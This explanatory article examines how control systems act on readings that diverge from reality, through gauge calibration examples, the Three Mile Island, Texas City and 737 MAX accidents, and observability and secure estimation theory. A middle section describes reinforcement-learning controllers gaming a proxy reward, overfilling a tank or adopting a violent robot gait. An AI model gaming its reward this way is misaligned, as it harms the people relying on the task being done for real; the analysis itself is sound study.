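# When sensor readings and physical reality come apart: indirect sensing, interlocks and learned controllers

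## What does it mean for a control system to misreport the state it governs?

A control system measures a physical process, compares the measurement with a target, and moves valves, motors or brakes to reduce the difference. Thermostats, autopilots, refineries and nuclear reactors all work this way. Often the sensor measures a proxy for the quantity that matters, such as pressure instead of liquid level, or an electrical signal instead of a valve's position. When the proxy stops tracking that quantity, the system keeps acting on a measurement that no longer describes the process.

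A control panel can misreport a valve's state by showing the command instead of the valve's position. Suppose an operator presses a button that cuts the current to a solenoid (an electromagnet that works the valve), and a lamp on the panel changes to "closed". If the lamp is wired to the solenoid's signal, it shows only that the valve was ordered to close, and the valve may have jammed halfway. *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* (Liptak, 2009) describes this wiring on the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979. The usual remedy is a limit switch, a contact that an extension on the valve shaft trips as the valve moves, described in the US Department of Energy's instrumentation handbook (1992). Liptak would add an alarm that sounds whenever the switch and the command disagree. Limit switches also fail, usually for mechanical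 reasons, and then somebody has to go and look at the valve.

A valve's true state is its actual position. Its sensed status is what the panel displays or the control program holds in memory. A state gap is a difference between the two large enough to matter.

### The feedback loop and its readings

The process has a true state x, which might include a level, a temperature and a flow. Sensors turn some part of x into a reading y. The system uses the readings to estimate the state, sometimes by simply converting units and sometimes with a mathematical model of the process. The controller, a device or program, compares this estimate, written x̂, with the target (the setpoint) and issues a command u. An actuator, such as a valve motor, carries out the command, which changes x, and the loop starts again.

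A reading has three parts:

y = h(x) + b + v

Here h describes how the sensor responds to the state, b is bias (an error that persists in one direction), and v is noise that scatters around zero. Averaging reduces noise but does not remove bias. If each reading of a tank's level scatters by 10 cm and the errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings scatters by about 1 cm. If the readings also have a bias of 90 cm, the average will still be off by about 90 cm, however many readings it includes.

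Standard control theory covers noise in much more depth than bias. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writes the reading as y = Cx + v, where the matrix C takes the place of h and the noise v is assumed to have zero mean. Under this assumption, the separation principle holds for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller separately, then combine them without any loss of performance. The controller acts on the estimate exactly as it would have acted on the true state.

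The estimator in that result works by prediction and correction. With A describing how the state moves by itself and B how commands move it, the estimate changes at the rate

Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

The first two terms predict the motion. The bracket compares the actual reading with the reading the estimate implies, and the gain L sets how strongly the difference corrects the estimate. Lee shows that, without noise or outside disturbances, the error e = x − x̂ shrinks to zero for any suitable L, even if the starting guess is bad.

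A constant bias b in the reading keeps the error from settling at zero. It settles instead where (A − LC)e = Lb. For a tank whose level changes only with the net inflow, A is 0 and C is 1, so e = −b. The estimator works as designed, but its estimate converges to the true level plus the full bias, and no choice of gain reduces that error.

### Five sources of a state gap

The panel lamp is an example of a fault in which a system reports a command as if it were an achieved result. The display shows the command u when it should show some function of the state x. Recalibration cannot help, because there is no measurement to recalibrate. Software alone can produce the same fault, for instance when a program marks a pump as running as soon as it has sent the start message.

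A control system can misreport the state it governs even when every instrument works, if the link between a proxy and its target has changed. A proxy reading measures one quantity to stand for another. The Department of Energy uses this distinction to classify level gauges as direct or indirect. A dipstick is direct because it measures the height of the oil itself, while a pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank is indirect because the level has to be inferred from the pressure. The formula for that inference was correct when the gauge was calibrated. If the liquid's density has changed since then, the same pressure corresponds to a different level, and the formula gives the wrong one.

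A drifting or stuck sensor is the more familiar problem. Its bias grows, or its reading freezes while the state changes. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), on the 2005 refinery explosion, describes an example. During the startup of a distillation tower, an operator shut the valve through which liquid left the bottom. The flow meter on that line fell only to 4,300 barrels a day, though little or nothing was flowing. Half an hour later, 20,000 barrels a day were going into the tower, and the panel still showed 4,100 coming out.

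The same tower also gave **a reading outside the sensor's valid range**. It was 170 feet tall, and its level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. Late that morning the transmitter read 88% and falling while the liquid stood at 98 feet. Beyond the end of its span, a sensor barely responds to level, so many different levels produce nearly the same reading. The tower used a displacer transmitter, which senses the buoyant force on a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covers that body, the output depends only on density, so the reading falls as the liquid heats up, even if the level is rising.

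Finally, **people or programs can misinterpret a correct reading** by treating it as a measure of something else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the plant's operators took a high water level in one vessel to mean that water covered the core in another.

Real cases mix these sources, and an investigator can easily stop at the first one found. *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) reports that during the night before the explosion the tower's transmitter indicated 2.7 m when the true level was 4 m, and that nobody had calibrated it for the density of the liquid. The missing calibration may well have contributed to the error. But by the CSB's dimensions, 2.7 m is the top of the transmitter's span, so even a correctly calibrated instrument could not have shown 4 m. Correcting the density setting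 would have left the larger fault, the limited span, in place.

### A tank that overflows while its gauge reads low

The pressure-and-density case repays working through, because nothing in it breaks. Liquid of a given density, standing to a given height, presses on the bottom of an open tank with a pressure (above that of the air) of

P = density × g × height

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². To get a level from a pressure gauge, the instrument turns the formula round:

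height = P / (density × g)

The gauge measures only P. A technician supplies the density at calibration, say 1000 kg per cubic metre for water.

Now a lighter liquid, with a density of 700 kg per cubic metre, fills the tank to 3.0 m. The pressure at the bottom is 700 × 9.81 × 3.0, or about 20,600 pascals. The instrument divides this by 1000 × 9.81 and displays 2.1 m. In general, the displayed level is the true level multiplied by the ratio of the actual density to the calibrated one, here 0.7. Because the error grows with the level, a fixed correction to the reading would not remove it.

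If a controller with a setpoint of 3.0 m is connected to this gauge, it opens the inlet because the reading is 0.9 m too low. The display reaches 3.0 m only when the pressure reaches about 29,400 pascals, which takes 3.0 / 0.7, or roughly 4.3 m, of the light liquid. If the tank is 4 m tall, it overflows when the display shows 2.8 m. Further filling can't raise the reading, so the controller keeps the inlet open while the tank spills. A high-level alarm set at 3.6 m on the same gauge never sounds. An interlock (a mechanism that blocks or forces an action whatever the controller commands) would also fail to trigger if it relied on that gauge.

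The gauge alone produced a state gap of 0.9 m at a true level of 3.0 m. The controller's corrections then increased the gap to 1.2 m at the rim.

A denser liquid reverses the error. An instrumentation exercise on ibiblio, an online library, describes a vessel whose level transmitter assumes a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 1.12. Adding pure acid raises the true level from 6 to 7 feet and the specific gravity to 1.35, so the indicator shows about 8.4 feet. A controller with a setpoint of 6 feet would drain the vessel to about 5 feet.

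Heating can cause a less obvious error when a display infers level from the pressure at the bottom of a tank. In a tank with vertical walls, warm liquid expands upward, but its mass stays the same, and so does the pressure on the bottom. If 2.1 m of liquid at 1000 kg per cubic metre swelled to 3.0 m at 700, a display calibrated for the cold liquid would still read 2.1 m. (Few liquids expand that much without boiling, but a smaller expansion causes an error in the same direction.) The Department of Energy describes this problem in reactor vessels and gives several remedies. On steam generators, a separate sensor measures steam pressure, and a circuit uses it to calculate the density and correct the level. On the pressurizer, the tank that regulates a reactor's pressure, plants may keep a second level detector with a cold calibration for use during maintenance.

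Someone can make such corrections only if they expect the change. Digital Refining's *Fundamentals of refinery safety* describes level instruments that use a "calibration specific gravity", which typically stays the same for months or years until a technician recalibrates the device. The composition of a refinery stream can change much faster.

### Controllers that learn

The tank's controller followed a written rule, so an engineer can read it to see why the tank overfilled. A learned controller gets at least part of its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. The term covers several quite different designs.

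In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more of it over time. Lee contrasts this learning from interaction and experience with traditional optimal control, which starts from a mathematical model and an explicit objective. Somebody must still choose the reward, which in physical systems is often computed from sensor readings.

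A program that learns by imitation is trained on logs that pair the readings at each moment with the action a human operator took, and it learns to produce similar actions from similar readings. The log limits what it can copy. If a good operator used to walk out and check the tank by eye before opening the inlet, the log records that they opened the inlet but omits the check.

In another common design, only the perception is learned. A neural network turns camera images into statements such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead", and hand-written rules decide when to brake. The network has the same role as the sensor and estimator in the tank's loop, and its output is also a proxy reading. Engineers can write down how a pressure gauge responds to density, but they rarely have an equation for how a network responds to fog.

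### A proxy as input and a proxy as reward

A proxy reading can do harm in any controller that acts on it. In reinforcement learning, it can also do harm during training if it is used as the reward. The 4 m tank example can separate these two problems if the tank has both a pressure gauge calibrated for water and a float that shows the true level.

Suppose first that the controller acts on the pressure gauge, while engineers compute the reward from the float. They train it on water, and it correctly learns to fill the tank until the gauge shows 3.0 m. When the lighter liquid arrives later, the controller starts to overfill the tank, just as the written rule did. The controller learned the right behavior, so correcting the gauge stops the overfilling.

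With the instruments swapped, the controller acts on the float, so its input is always right, but its reward depends on the pressure gauge. The reward is minus the distance between the gauge reading and 3.0 m, and training uses the light liquid. Holding the true level at 3.0 m gives a reading of 2.1 m and a reward of −0.9, while filling the tank to the rim gives a reading of 2.8 m and a reward of −0.2. Unless something else penalises the spill, the controller learns to fill the tank until the float shows 4 m. Correcting the pressure gauge after training doesn't change this behaviour, because the controller no longer uses the gauge. Engineers would have to retrain the controller with a better reward.

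*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies the reward version of this problem in a more practical setting, a simulated legged robot. On real legged robots, a violent gait can produce ground forces that saturate the accelerometers and inflate the measured speed, so a reward for speed encourages the violent gait. The researchers imitated this by adding a bonus of ten times the contact force to the reward whenever the robot moved fast enough and the force passed a threshold. A standard learning algorithm trained with the bonus did worse on the original task, scored without the bonus, than a comparison learner that never received it. The experiment is good evidence of how a corrupted reward affects training, but weaker evidence of how often real accelerometers fail this way, because the researchers wrote the failure in by hand.

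A controller's actions and the score for those actions can also depend on the same estimate. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a controller to bring a system to rest with little effort. The controller has only partial measurements, so it acts on a model's estimate of the full state. The natural reward also depends on the full state. The paper reports that computing the reward from the true state, while the critic (the part of the learner that predicts future reward) worked from the estimate, destabilised the critic's training whenever the two states differed. It therefore uses the estimate for the reward too. This is a sensible choice, and often the only feasible one in a working plant, where the true state isn't known. But an error in the estimate then affects both the controller's action and the score for that action, so a good score is no evidence that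 the estimate was right.

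## How have indirect readings led plants and aircraft into accidents?

Control rooms and cockpits have many instruments, so a misleading reading usually appears alongside correct ones. At Three Mile Island in 1979, at the Texas City refinery in 2005 and on two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, people or software acted on a misleading reading that conflicted with other available readings. After each accident, people also argued over how much blame belonged to the operators and how much to those who designed and maintained the equipment.

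### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a closed loop under high pressure. A separate stream of water, the feedwater, carried the heat away by turning into steam. The pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop, normally held water with a cushion of steam above it. A relief valve at the top of the tank let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

The feedwater stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March. According to the preliminary chronology in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the relief valve opened three to six seconds later, at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). Within 15 seconds the pressure had dropped to 2,205 psi, low enough for the valve to close, but it stayed open. The panel light was wired to the solenoid's signal, so it did not show the leak. Operators isolated the valve after about 2.3 hours. Liptak credits the incoming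 shift with spotting the leak, after the plant had lost 32,000 gallons of coolant.

The pump status was similarly misleading. All three auxiliary feedwater pumps were running within 30 seconds, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators until the eighth minute.

The pressurizer's level gauge did more harm than either, although it seems to have measured the level in its own tank well enough. No instrument measured the water covering the core, so operators judged the amount of coolant from the pressurizer. That works for most leaks, because the level falls as the loop loses water, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the plant was losing coolant.

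After two minutes, pressure had fallen to 1,600 psi, which automatically started the emergency pumps that inject water into the loop. The level reading kept climbing and went off the top of its scale. An operator shut off one injection pump at about four and a half minutes and another at about ten and a half. The crew restarted injection soon afterwards but ran it intermittently, apparently still guided by the level reading. Between 75 and 100 minutes into the accident, they stopped the main coolant pumps because the pumps were vibrating. The core then began to heat up.

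The control panel already showed evidence that the reactor was not full of water. Six minutes into the accident, the pressure bottomed out at 1,350 psi, with water in the reactor's outlet pipe at 584°F. Water at 584°F boils at about that pressure, so the two readings together meant that coolant was turning to steam. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control room displayed both numbers but nothing that combined them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were out of their sight.

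Fifteen minutes into the accident, a safety disk burst on the tank that collected the relief valve's discharge, which is hard to explain if the valve had closed in the first 15 seconds. The discharge pipe also reached about 285°F, and one plant procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures there, and they attributed the extra heat to the relief valve's first opening.

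To remedy the problem with the level gauge, Liptak proposes using a pressure difference to weigh the column of water between the bottom of the reactor and the top of the pressurizer. Boiling lowers that weight even when the level rises. Sensing weight would have been better at Three Mile Island, where a gauge for height gave the wrong impression of how much water there was, even though a gauge that sensed weight gave the wrong height in the previous section's tank example.

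On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio went through almost the same first twenty minutes as Three Mile Island did eighteen months later. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and his crew shut off the injection pumps. He then worked out what was happening, and the plant escaped serious damage.

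Derivan blames the training given by Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors. It taught operators never to let the injection pumps fill the pressurizer completely, and anyone who broke that rule failed the certification exam. The rule suited leaks lower in the loop, which make pressure and level fall together. Nobody had correctly analysed a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. Derivan cites an internal Babcock & Wilcox memo of November 1977 that defended his crew's response and assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction.

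The Commission agreed that the operators' inappropriate actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the control room's design. It described how a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned the company in writing 13 months before the accident, urging it to send operators clear instructions about leaving emergency cooling on, but no new instructions followed.

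Derivan goes too far in accusing the investigators of leaving out the manufacturer's own misunderstanding, because the Commission says in its overview that the regulator, the utility and its suppliers shared the operators' lack of understanding. He also has a personal stake in the question, having made the same mistake himself. Still, by his count, about a dozen operators at two plants read the same gauge and took the same wrong action, which individual carelessness doesn't explain well.

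Eight days after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to instruct their operators not to rely on pressurizer level alone. Once low pressure had started the injection pumps, operators were to leave them on until the plant met set conditions. One was that the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. The better-known reform came the following year. According to the Commission's *Task II.D*, the post-accident action plan called on all licensed plants and applicants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, and the Commission clarified the requirement in November 1980. Position indicators help operators detect a stuck valve, but the rule about boiling also covers leaks that no valve indicator would show.

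### Texas City, 2005

At Texas City, the level reading for a refinery tower fell while the true level rose. The tower separated raffinate, a petroleum product, into lighter and heavier parts, and operators were restarting it after a maintenance shutdown. The figures below come from the timeline in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The Board's investigators calculated the true levels after the accident.

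| Time, 23 March | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 a.m. | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At all these times the liquid covered the transmitter's displacer, so the reading could change only with the liquid's density. Investigators tested the instrument in three fluids and calculated that, fully submerged, it would read 100% at a specific gravity of 0.705. The cold raffinate had a specific gravity of about 0.67. At 300°F, the temperature at the base when the tower overflowed, it was about 0.55, for which the submerged instrument would read 78%, the value the panel showed. For most of the morning, then, the level reading roughly tracked the liquid's temperature.

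The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used in a different process with a different liquid. Technicians didn't normally receive the data sheets because an engineer kept them in his office. Operators had reported before the restart that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors put off the repair until after it.

Calibrating the transmitter for the hot liquid would probably have kept its reading at or above the top of the scale instead of letting it drift down, though it would not have extended the transmitter's range. This could have mattered because the operator at the control board believed the tower was safe as long as the level stayed within the transmitter's range, and the falling reading was well within that range. He also expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, as it had in earlier startups.

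The backups had failed as well. An alarm tied to the transmitter sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point. A separate switch should have triggered another alarm at 7.9 feet, but its worn parts jammed, and the operator took the lack of an alarm as confirmation that the level had fallen. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks because the startup was beginning, then signed the checks off as complete.

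The operator could still have detected the error from the flow meters. Even with the false outflow reading, the two meters together implied that liquid was accumulating at about 660 barrels an hour, which contradicted a level reading that fell steadily for three hours. But the two flows appeared on different screens, and he had no instruction, on the display or in the startup procedure, to subtract one from the other. After a similar refinery accident at Milford Haven in 1994, Britain's safety regulator had recommended displays that show this balance.

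By 12:42 p.m. the operator was worried that no liquid was leaving the tower, and he began opening the outlet valve. Liquid started to leave at 12:59, and the total amount in the tower soon began to fall. But the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so the tower's contents heated faster, expanded, and spilled over the top at about 1:14. Relief valves sent 51,900 gallons towards a drum with an open stack. The drum's level alarm also failed. The vapour cloud ignited at 1:20, and the explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

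BP put much of the blame on its staff. Control Engineering's *Texas City refinery accident investigation* reports that the company's final report listed failure to follow procedures among the critical factors, and EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that BP had fired several employees. The blame was partly justified, because the startup procedure called for an automatic outlet valve and a 50% level. The faulty transmitter never read below 78%, so an automatic valve relying on it would probably have kept draining the tower.

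The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that management had tolerated such departures for years. Most of the 19 startups in the previous five years had deviated from the written procedures, and operators kept the tower's liquid level high because losing flow from the bottom would shut down the furnace. The tower had no automatic shutdown or interlock for high level. An interlock that cut the feed at the existing alarm point would have worked even with the faulty transmitter, but crews routinely filled past that point, so they would have had to disable it or change how they started the unit. Following the procedure might have prevented the explosion, but BP had let it become optional even though it was the main protection against overfilling.

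### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

On the 737 MAX, the software acted directly on the false reading. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new on this model, operated in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors in Indonesia's official report.

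Technicians in Denpasar fitted a replacement left sensor to the Lion Air aircraft on 28 October 2018. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account by Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the sensor had a 21-degree bias that the installation test did not detect. The error dated from an earlier overhaul. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and US regulators later revoked the shop's certificate.

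The fault appeared on the next flight, to Jakarta. The captain's control column shook throughout to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and they landed safely. Afterwards they reported some of the malfunctions but did not mention that the column had shaken or that they had switched off the motor.

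Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The flight recorder shows the 21-degree disagreement between the two sensors by the time the aircraft reached 80 knots on the runway. The captain's control column began shaking as the nose lifted. Warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed followed, because the aircraft also used angle of attack to correct those readings. At one point the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar display showed. The controller answered 900 feet, which was between what the two altimeters showed by then, so it did little to show which one was right.

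About two minutes after liftoff, the flaps finished retracting and automatic trim ran nose-down for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive, but it started as soon as they retracted the flaps a second time. Flight recorder data show that MCAS pushed the nose down 13 times over the next three minutes or so, usually for a few seconds. The captain generally countered with nose-up trim, and MCAS began again some seconds later. During this time the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had struggled to find. The checklist addressed a real symptom but did nothing about the stabilizer. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

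The other angle-of-attack sensor provided the most useful contrary evidence, but the aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between the two. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that Boeing called the alert inessential to flying the aircraft, while investigators said its absence had made the miscalibrated sensor harder to document. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training described MCAS. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

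Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction with an existing procedure. The assumption had some basis, since the previous crew had found the right switches. Albright (2019), in *case study lion air 610*, argues from a pilot's point of view that the dispute over blame may obscure the need for better pilot training. But MCAS stopped and restarted, unlike a classic runaway, which is continuous, and it did so amid warnings that pointed to airspeed and altitude.

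The second accident weakens the argument that training is enough. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the crew reported a flight control problem and that all 157 people on board died. One of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors had also begun to give false readings. Boeing had by then issued a bulletin about the switches, and the crew used them. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer then said that manual trim was not working. Electric trim was later restored, and the automatic nose-down command returned.

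US regulators cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount, because it can't tell which one is wrong. This is tolerable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The system also acts only once for each episode of high angle of attack, instead of repeatedly, and can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. These limits also help if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Regulators also required a working disagreement alert and new pilot training.

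### Better sensors, comparisons or training

The gap between readings and reality had different sources in these accidents. At Three Mile Island, the valve light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position, and operators drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate pressurizer level. At Texas City, the level transmitter had a limited range and an outdated density setting, and a flow reading was false. On the Lion Air aircraft, a constant bias in one sensor was enough to create the gap.

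A better sensor would probably have prevented two of the accidents. If the control room had shown the relief valve's true position, the operators could have closed the block valve behind it within minutes. A level instrument that reached higher up the Texas City tower would have shown the overfill. The 737 MAX case is less clear. A working sensor would have saved the Lion Air flight, but a sensor on another aircraft failed less than five months later, and the software would have responded to that failure in the same way.

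The case for comparing existing readings is stronger, because it would have exposed the error in every case without any new sensor: pressure against temperature at Three Mile Island, inflow against outflow at Texas City, and the left sensor against the right on the 737 MAX. To be of much use, the comparison had to be automatic or at least shown on one screen, since an operator facing a hundred alarms is unlikely to look up the boiling point of water at 1,350 psi. The field of fault detection deals with how to build such checks and how large a disagreement should count.

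The evidence on training is less consistent. The Davis-Besse crew recovered from the same fault that the Three Mile Island crew later failed to handle, and the Lion Air crew on the flight to Jakarta recovered from the one that brought down the next flight. Skilled crews can evidently prevent an accident, but the later crews did not, partly because the first crews' lessons never reached them. Texas City also had a precedent. In 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled, and its level reading stuck at 91% while operators struggled for 24 hours.

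These cases also offer no general rule about whether to trust the automation or the operator. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system correctly started the injection pumps in response to falling pressure, which was a true sign of the leak, but the operators went by the level and shut the pumps off. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were right to resist MCAS, which was relying only on the false angle reading, while they could feel and see the nose going down.

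## When can the true state be worked out from the readings at all?

The comparisons that could have exposed the errors at Three Mile Island and Texas City used both readings and known physical relations, such as the boiling point of water at a given pressure. Control theory has a test for whether such readings and relations are enough to determine the true state. A system that passes is called observable, a concept the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960.

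The standard test applies to a plant that a computer samples at regular steps, numbered k, and that follows linear equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

A, B and C have the same roles as in the estimator described earlier, but Ax + Bu is now the next state instead of a rate of change. The plant is observable if the readings and commands over enough steps fit only one starting state. The equations then give every later state.

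### Counting independent equations

Each reading gives one equation for the unknown parts of the state. Solving for two unknowns takes two independent equations. A single sensor can provide both over two readings, because the state changes between them in a way the model describes.

The commands are known, so an engineer can subtract their effect from the readings, which leaves Cx(0), then CAx(0), then CA²x(0), and so on. The test stacks the rows of C, CA and further products up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of unknowns, and finds the rank of the stack, which is the number of linearly independent rows. The plant is observable if the rank is n. Later readings cannot raise the rank, because their rows are combinations of the earlier ones. If the rank is less than n, different initial states can produce the same readings, however long the record.

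### A tank whose gauge has an unknown bias

Suppose a gauge reads y = x + b, where x is the level in a tank and b is an unknown constant bias. Because b never changes, we can treat it as a second state variable alongside x.

Suppose the level x in a tank changes only through a metered inflow u, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the gauge reads x + b, where b is a constant error. Every reading adds the same row, (1, 1), to the observability matrix, so the rank stays at 1, but there are two unknowns, x and b. If the gauge reads 2.1 m, the level may be 2.1 m with a correct gauge or 3.0 m with a gauge that reads 0.9 m low. Raising the level by 0.5 m moves the reading to 2.6 m in both cases. The readings show how much the level has changed, but no number of them can determine the starting level.

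Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026) ran into this limit in *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, while designing a controller that plans from recorded inputs and outputs instead of written equations. Working from data did not remove the ambiguity, so to estimate a constant offset in the output, they had to assume that the plant, unlike the metered tank, does not accumulate its inputs.

If the tank has a drain through which a tenth of the liquid escapes at each step, then x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), the rows become (1, 1) and (0.9, 1), and the rank is 2. With no inflow, a true level of 3.0 m falls to 2.7 m, and a gauge that reads 0.9 m low shows 2.1 m and then 1.8 m. Since this drop of 0.3 m is a tenth of the initial level, that level must have been 3.0 m and the bias −0.9 m.

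This calculation multiplies the drop by ten, so it also multiplies any error in the drop by ten. A longer record reduces the multiplier. After ten steps without inflow, the level has fallen by about 65%, so the multiplier is about 1.5.

A longer record does not help if the drain coefficient is wrong. If 12% of the liquid really escapes at each step, the readings go from 2.1 m to 1.74 m, and the calculation gives a level of 3.6 m and a bias of −1.5 m. The gauge supplied only the size of the drop, and the rest of the answer came from the model. **A physical model can stand in for a second sensor only as far as somebody knows the model.**

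An unknown leak shows how little it takes to lose the answer. Let the draining tank also lose a constant amount ℓ per step, so that x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) − ℓ. There are now three unknowns, with rows (1, 1, 0), (0.9, 1, −1) and (0.81, 1, −1.9). The last row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 2. Two quite different tanks then produce identical readings:

| | Starting level | Bias | Leak per step | Successive readings, no inflow |
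|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge, no leak | 3.0 m | −0.9 m | 0 | 2.1, 1.8, 1.53 m |
| Correct gauge, leak | 2.1 m | 0 | 0.09 m | 2.1, 1.8, 1.53 m |

If somebody had checked the gauge, the leak would show up after one step as a fall in the reading that the drain could not explain. Son, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, report that an estimator of this kind can't recover more unknown constants, alongside the state, than there are measured outputs. The leaking tank exceeds this limit because it has two unknown constants and one output. The metered tank is within the limit, with one unknown constant and one output, but its true state still can't be worked out from the readings.

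Even a correct estimate of the offset can lead to the wrong control action. The controller that Heinze Faro and colleagues propose adds the estimated offset to its predictions and steers the measured output to the target. This is right when the offset is a real disturbance to the controlled quantity. But if the offset is a gauge bias of −0.9 m, the reading settles at a 3.0 m target while the true tank level is 3.9 m. The equations are the same in both cases, so an engineer has to decide which case applies.

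### How many sensors can be wrong?

Sensors can fail in worse ways than a constant bias. A broken sensor can freeze or jump, and an attacker who controls one can make it report anything. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many sensors can be wrong in arbitrary ways before the true state can no longer be recovered. Their result covers ordinary faults too, since it doesn't depend on why a reading is wrong.

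An estimator can recover a plant's state exactly despite q corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors. An attacker could change q of those readings to match the false state, while the other q still matched the true one. Either state would then explain all the data with q corrupted sensors, so the estimator could not tell which was true. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with five sensors and two candidate states that agree on one sensor. If two of the other four sensors match one state and two match the other, both states remain possible.

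The count is simplest when each sensor alone, read over time, is enough to recover the state. Any two states then differ on every sensor, which gives two thresholds:

- With q + 1 sensors, up to q corrupted ones can't go unnoticed if they make any difference to the state estimate, because at least one correct sensor will contradict them.
- With 2q + 1 sensors, the correct ones outnumber the corrupted ones, and the state is recoverable.

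For a single fault, that means two sensors to notice it, as on the redesigned 737 MAX, and three to correct it.

In most plants, a single sensor does not determine the whole state. The general requirement is that the plant stays observable after losing any set of sensors of a given size, which *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls sparse observability. In *On Redundant Observability*, Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) proved that detecting q corrupted sensors requires observability after the loss of any q sensors, and correcting them requires it after the loss of any 2q. For example, if only two of a tower's forty instruments respond to the level, one false level reading can be detected but not corrected.

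Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, for almost all choices of the matrices A and C, a plant can correct errors in any minority of its sensors, which is the most that any plant can do. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. A real plant's matrices have many entries that are exactly zero, because a thermometer in one vessel doesn't respond to the level in another, so an engineer still has to check the particular plant.

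The theorem assumes an exactly known linear model, readings without noise, and a fixed set of at most q corrupted sensors. With noise, the state can still be estimated, but only approximately. Mishra and colleagues point out that three noisy sensors will disagree slightly even when none is corrupted, so a simple majority no longer gives the exact state, and the estimator has to look for sensors that stay consistent over a long period. For noise of limited size, Lee, Shim and Eun showed that corruption small enough to pass as noise can shift the estimate by at most an amount proportional to the noise limit.

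The assumption that only a limited number of sensors are corrupted is harder to defend, because one error can affect them all. If a tank has three pressure gauges calibrated for water and is filled to 3.0 m with the lighter liquid from the earlier example, all three gauges show 2.1 m, and a majority vote gives the wrong level.

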